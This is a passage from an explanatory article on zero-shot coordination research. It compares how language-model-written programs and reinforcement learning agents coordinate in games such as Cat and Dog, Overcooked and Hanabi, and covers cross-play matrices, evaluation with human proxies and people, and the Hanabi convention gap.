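But newer models don't always handle Cat and Dog better. When Hayler's team ran GPT-5.6 Sol as a text agent, it used the light 89% to 95% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.2 had. Claude Opus 5 never removed the barrier at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. The two Overcooked kitchens with a button that reveals the recipe pose much the same problem as Cat and Dog, yet programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 129 and 133 across runs there.

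Differences between the games explain some of this. In those kitchens, a correct dish earns 20, a wrong one loses 20, and pressing the button loses 5. Ignoring the time each takes, a private code beats the button only if the partner reads it correctly more than 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% in Cat and Dog. A cook also sees what happens and can change course, while Alice gets a single move. Testing can't help Alice much, because both light codes beat removing the barrier in self-play.

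The prompts also differed. Hayler's included a warning that incompatible conventions often cause failures. Chirra's went further, with an instruction to "avoid relying on a private convention" that works only when both roles use the same policy, which is close to a coordination-friendly definition. Chirra's team did not run its coding agents on Hayler's nine games, so nobody has separated the effect of the prompt from that of the extra time and tools.

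### Whether shared training data supplies the agreement

Two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 start from the same network, trained on the same text, and even models from rival companies have learned from many of the same books and websites. Two reinforcement learning agents that start from random weights have no such shared background. One could therefore object that the programs cooperate because the language models that wrote them already shared conventions.

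The simplest version of this objection is that the models remembered published solutions to the benchmarks. Chirra's team tested this by asking the models about them. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens and got no credit for describing the coordination problems they pose, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all six. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six kitchens but couldn't draw any of them exactly. Memory of published solutions also can't explain Astra's results in two new kitchens that the researchers designed, where its programs averaged 66 and 77 across runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents trained with PPO.

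These checks don't rule out more general shared habits. Two models might both try the top counter first or give way to a partner carrying a finished dish, and a quiz about Overcooked wouldn't reveal that. Programs written by different models scored higher together than agents from different runs of the best earlier methods, but those models were also trained on much of the same text.

Similar training data isn't enough by itself to make models agree on a code, though. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were presumably trained on similar text about cats, dogs and lights, but they chose opposite codes. The gap between self-play and cross-play also grew when Chirra's team asked the same models to maximise self-play alone. If similar training made the models agree regardless of their goal, changing the goal should not have mattered so much.

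In Hanabi the models did bring outside knowledge. Four of them scored 83% to 89% when asked to recall the Level 1 conventions, and they solved 42% to 75% of the worked examples. Fable had therefore probably read about the conventions before it scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, but it hadn't been told to use them. Its score rose to 20.25 because it was given the text and knew that its partner would follow it. An agent that knew nothing about the H-group would presumably have started with a lower score.

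Whether shared knowledge should count against an agent depends on its partners. Chirra and colleagues note that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean when they cooperate with strangers, much as most of Schelling's respondents chose heads when trying to match a partner's choice. Habits that language models learn from similar text are useful when the partner is a program written by another language model, which is likely to share them. With a human partner, these habits help only where people have them too, and Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people.

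## Measuring whether agents understand partners they were not trained with

Researchers usually test how well a training method's agents work with unfamiliar partners by scoring every pairing of agents from its separate runs and recording the scores in a table called a cross-play matrix.

### A cross-play matrix for Cat and Dog

Suppose a method produces three different teams in three runs. In run A, Alice turns the light on for a cat. In run B, she turns it on for a dog. In run C, she removes the barrier, and Bob leaves if he sees only the light. Suppose also that every Bob names the animal if he can see it.

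| | Bob from A | Bob from B | Bob from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from A | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Alice from B | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Alice from C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The self-play scores lie on the diagonal, and the other six entries are cross-play scores. For S runs, the two averages are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

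Here they are 8.33 and −1.5, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 9.83 points.

Alice from A earns 0.5 with Bob from C, but Alice from C earns 5 with Bob from A. Testing each pair of runs in only one seating would not reveal this difference. The average of −1.5 is also unlike any single pair's score, so it helps to look at the whole matrix, where compatible runs show up as blocks of high scores.

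A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows only that separate training runs produce compatible behavior. If every Alice left the game immediately, both scores would be 1 and the gap would be zero, although removing the barrier would earn five times as much. Comparing methods therefore requires the cross-play score as well as the gap.

### One bad run spoils many pairs

The 12 Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained with Other-Play and the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 15.32 in cross-play, or 18.28 without the worst agent. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, 11 of which include the worst agent, so its average score with the others works out to only about 0.5.

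Those 11 bad results all come from one training run, but the usual standard error formula treats them as independent. Suppose each run has a one-in-twelve chance of turning out this badly, and a pair scores 18.28 if both its runs are good and 0.5 otherwise. If the experiment were repeated with 12 new runs each time, the average score would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the formula for 66 independent scores gives about 0.8.

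Wolski and colleagues avoid the problem with a method from Forkel and colleagues, in which each run plays with only one other run from any given implementation. Eight runs of the same implementation then form four pairs with no agent in common, instead of 28 overlapping pairs, and the error estimate reflects how few runs there were. Bad runs still affect the average score just as much. In one of Wolski's implementations, three of the eight runs were noticeably weak. At least one of them would appear in 18 of the 28 overlapping pairs, or 64%, and on average in the same share of the four separate pairs.

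Having enough runs matters more, because cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values and a small sample can miss a cluster. If self-play in Cat and Dog learns each light code half the time, all four runs in a four-run experiment will learn the same code one time in eight. Their cross-play score will then be a perfect 10, although the long-run average is 0.

However, each extra run takes up to nine hours in Yokai, over 40 hours in two-player Hanabi and over 100 hours in five-player Hanabi. For their main Hanabi results, Forkel's team used four or five runs and the ordinary error formula, partly because runs take so long and partly to match earlier papers. This makes little difference for their two-player high-entropy agents, since almost every pair scores the same. It matters more for the low-entropy agents, whose reported cross-play score is 15.45 with a standard error of 1.89.

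### From a new seed to a new person

A test partner can differ from the training partner in many ways. The table lists the common tests, roughly in order of how much the partner's interpretation of an action can vary.

| Test partner | What can differ from the training partner |
|---|---|
| another seed | the random choices made during training |
| another implementation | also the network design, settings and code |
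| another algorithm | also the assumption about partners used in training |
| a held-out set of partners | whatever its designer chose to vary |
| a human proxy | habits learned from one group's recorded games |
| a person | also skill, attention and willingness to adapt |

Yu and colleagues call testing with partners from other seeds of the same algorithm intra-algorithm cross-play, and testing with partners from other algorithms inter-algorithm cross-play. Lucas and Allen's tournament of nine algorithms is an example of inter-algorithm cross-play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests the agent with its own partners, then with other seeds, agents from other algorithms, a clone of human players and finally people.

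The order is only approximate. A clone of one club's players may be a narrower test than a good set of hand-written programs, and a method can do well on a later test after failing an earlier one. For example, an agent that has learned to follow its partner may play well with people who lead but badly with a copy of itself.

Almost all published tests of zero-shot coordination have varied the random seed but not the implementation. Wolski's team tested whether this shortcut is safe for Other-Play in nine-card Yokai. They built 22 implementations, using three kinds of network and varying the size of the entropy bonus and details of PPO such as the discount factor, learning-rate schedule and weight initialization. They trained each one eight times, which gave 176 joint policies.

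They then discarded the 11 implementations that averaged below 5 in self-play, so that low scores caused by incompetence would not be mistaken for misunderstandings. Among the remaining 11, agents from different runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). These intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be about a third of a point.

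For Other-Play in this game, then, agents trained with different code have little or no more trouble working together than agents trained with the same code and different seeds. The test may still understate how much independent designers' implementations would vary, because one team made all the variations by changing settings in a single kind of algorithm. Separate teams might interpret Other-Play itself differently, for instance by listing different symmetries.

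### Agreement between runs and agreement with people

In 2020, Hu's team described cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people. In their small experiment, the agent whose training method scored better in cross-play also did better with board game players. More recent results in Hanabi fit this description poorly. Chirra and colleagues tested eight methods that received only the rules of the game, first in cross-play between agents trained with different seeds and then with the human proxies from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge.

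| Method | With other runs | With human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief, level 6, trained with PPO | 24.32 | 14.92 |
| Off-belief, level 4, original version | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 19.43 | 17.02 |
| Claude Opus 5's programs | 19.35 | 18.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's programs | 18.74 | 15.53 |
| PPO, ordinary entropy | 15.63 | 13.60 |

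A designer who picked the method with the best inter-seed score, high-entropy PPO, would have chosen the worst of the eight methods for partnering with the proxies. Across all eight, the correlation between the inter-seed and proxy rankings is −0.05, or practically none, though eight methods are too few to estimate it precisely.

This can happen because separate runs can share a convention that outsiders don't, as Gemini's programs did in Cat and Dog.

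The two versions of off-belief learning have inter-seed scores about half a point apart, but their scores with the proxies differ by almost five points. The original version uses Q-learning and stops at level 4, while the newer one uses PPO and goes to level 6, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop. Wolski's reassuring result for Other-Play may not hold for off-belief learning.

Chirra and colleagues call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers. A method needs a high score because, if its runs learn incompatible codes, any given stranger will be incompatible with some of them. A single agent from a method with incompatible runs could still coordinate well with people by luck, or because its designer selected it through tests with them.

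Average scores with the proxies can hide how a team fails, so Dizdarević and colleagues also report medians for their baseline agents. In two-player games, Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play average 14.01 and 13.91, but their medians are 16 and 19. A typical game with the Other-Play agent therefore scores higher, but more of its games must score very low. If the games it doesn't lose average 20 points, it loses all three lives in about 30% of games. DeepSeek-R1, when told the conventions, averages 9.91 with a median of 0. At least half its games score nothing, so the rest must average nearly 20. The level-4 off-belief agent is both strong and consistent, with an average of 21.04 and a median of 22.

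### What people think of the agent

A score also doesn't measure whether people want to keep playing with an agent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared the best Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-written program that had crashed when Bard's team paired it with their trained agents. Each of 29 people played three games with one agent and three with the other, in varying order and without knowing which was which. They answered questions after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

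Average scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Mental effort was the only question on which neither agent clearly did better, and some participants said that playing with the Other-Play agent took little effort because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

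The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced players judged the Other-Play agent much more harshly than the ten novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves don't follow a familiar pattern.

Three participants scored 24 in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with the Other-Play agent, but only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Bad scores therefore can't explain why these three participants, at least, disliked the Other-Play agent.

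The study found no difference in scores, but with 29 participants and such noisy scores, it could easily have missed a moderate one. One participant's totals with the two agents were 57 points apart, out of a possible 75, and the researchers didn't control which decks people received. Participants' preference between the agents is much clearer, though the study tested only one agent of each type in one game.

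The highest-scoring agent can also be the one people prefer. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three learned agents and then ranked them. Forty-eight ranked the paper's own agent first. It averaged 476 points, compared with 370 for GOAT and 356 for GAMMA. People would probably notice a lead of nearly 29% over the next-best agent. When scores are closer, people may care more about whether they can follow what an agent is doing.

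Researchers have rarely tested directly whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as play with people does. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) have designed a study to test this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. In their game, two players must land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers will rank agents by their play with held-out programs and then by their play with people. Their own agents train with simulated partners that have human-like reaction delays and miss small changes in speed or tilt. These agents matched the strongest baselines in early cross-play tests, but the researchers have not yet run the tests with people.

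### Comparing failures with the literal odds

In Hanabi, the convention gap offers another view of how players interpret each other. For N plays, Fukushima and colleagues define it as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that play i fails, given only the hints and the visible cards, and yᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 otherwise.

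The worked example shows how to calculate p̂. Hints have revealed that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. Excluding the copies the player can see, the card could be any of eight: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of these are playable and five would fail, so p̂ is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions fail less often than that, the gap is positive.

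Fukushima's team proved that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- the shuffle is fair
- the player acts only on what the game has shown
- the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content

Under these conditions, every deck that fits the record of the game is equally likely, so the literal odds are the true odds. In simulations of over two million plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

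The table shows the gap for five levels of off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves, and for people on the site hanab.live.

| Player | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
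| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

The higher levels play much riskier cards than level 1, judging by literal information alone, yet they fail less often. Fukushima and Puphal traced three-quarters of the gap between level 5's predicted and actual failure rates to plays made immediately after a partner named the card's colour. Based on literal information, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. The agents have learned that a colour hint usually marks a playable card.

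The gap can also show how well people understand an artificial partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 recorded games in which people played with one of three hand-written programs, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives informative hints. Intentional chooses hints meant to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also tries to infer from the person's hints which action they are meant to prompt.

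| Partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |

People took similar literal risks with all three programs but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The gap was also smaller with Outer when the researchers compared games by the same person, so differences between participants can't explain it. Here, a measure based only on the moves detects something close to what Siu's team asked about in a questionnaire.

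### What the gap does not prove

A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who favours hints about playable cards also produces such a gap. Fukushima and colleagues simulated such partners paired with a player who always plays the hinted card, and found gaps of up to 15.5 points. Fukushima and Puphal therefore treat conventions as an interpretation of the gap and support that interpretation with other evidence. Researchers would need to swap partners in experiments to tell a shared code from a habit that one player has learned to exploit.

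A gap of zero is equally hard to interpret. Outer almost never plays a card unless the play is certain to succeed, so its own plays almost always have a gap of zero, no matter how much its human partner's hints imply.

A larger gap also does not necessarily mean better play. People playing with Full had the largest gap of the three groups, but those playing with Intentional had the highest average score.

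### Finding the misunderstanding

A drop in cross-play score can help show which signals the partners misread. Level 1 averages 21.09 points with a copy of itself but 19.33 with level 5. Fukushima and Puphal found that level 5 still treats its partner's colour hints as invitations to play. 13.3% of these plays fail when the hint comes from level 1, compared with about 1% when level 5 plays with a copy of itself. Level 1 hardly ever fails in the same situation, because it does not infer from the choice of hint that a card is playable.

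Levels 2 to 5 work much better together. When level 2 plays with level 5, their gaps are nearly equal, at 13.4 and 14.0 points, and the team scores about as well as two copies of level 2. Level 5 seems to take fewer literal risks because level 2's hints prompt fewer of them.

People and the agents differ most in how they use hints that refer to a card they don't touch, as in the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal looked at 193 plays in which a person played a card that no hint had ever touched, right after a colour hint about a different card. Going by the literal odds, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely makes such plays, and when it does, it barely beats the literal odds.

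Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a hint about one card that means "play another card". Its levels all build on a literal reading of hints, so such a code may have no starting point. The hanab.live community teaches its players the code, so they don't have to discover it.

### Taking a convention away

Fukushima and Puphal used level-5 agents in their experiment with forbidden plays. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program made it take its next-best move instead. The agents played the same 1,000 decks with and without each restriction.

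Blocking any frequent move will disturb a game, whatever the move means, so the researchers also blocked plays at random, equally often. Blocking the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the average score by 0.39 points, while random blocking lowered it by 0.27. The difference attributable to the convention itself is only about 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

Blocking the eight largest contributors together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. The agents could often get round a single block by waiting, which helps to explain the difference. When the program stopped them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, they made many of the blocked plays on a later turn, and these succeeded as often as before. This block lowered the score by 2.03 points, compared with 5.77 when the agents could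 never play a card that they knew only by colour.

These agents could not retrain, so the measured losses are the most a team would lose if it could learn other ways to communicate. Even so, a convention's share of the gap is a poor measure of its importance.

### What a clone keeps

Human proxies are useful only if they keep the conventions of the people they imitate. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by training a plain clone on 1,700 of the human games released for the coordination challenge, and a second clone on 1,700 level-5 games. Both clones lost nearly every game they played with copies of themselves, so the researchers paired each one with a level-5 agent and measured only the clone's own plays.

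| Situation | Gap, people | Gap, clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| after a colour hint about a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| after a rank hint about a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone of people had learned the common convention of playing the newest card straight after a colour hint about it. Its gap there was 59.9 points, slightly more than level 5's 56.8. In the rarer situations in the table, it did no better than the literal odds, and sometimes worse. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time, because it had learned that people sometimes make such plays but not when they make them. The clone of level 5 kept most of level 5's habits, so 1,700 games can be enough to learn conventions that come up often.

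The choice of test partner weakens this result, however. Level 5 hardly ever uses a finesse, where a hint about one card means "play another". A perfect imitation of a person might mistake one of level 5's hints for a finesse, play the wrong card and fail. Low gaps in these situations could therefore come partly from differences between human conventions and level 5's, not only from poor imitation. Pairing the clone with people who know the finesse would separate the two explanations.

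Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. In their experiments, clones of level 5 kept more of its conventions when trained on more games, so the challenge's proxies may have kept the finesse too. If they haven't, an agent that misreads finesses could still score well with them. Only about 4% of people's plays on hanab.live follow a hint about a different card, so the average score of the human games gives little indication of whether a proxy has learned such plays.
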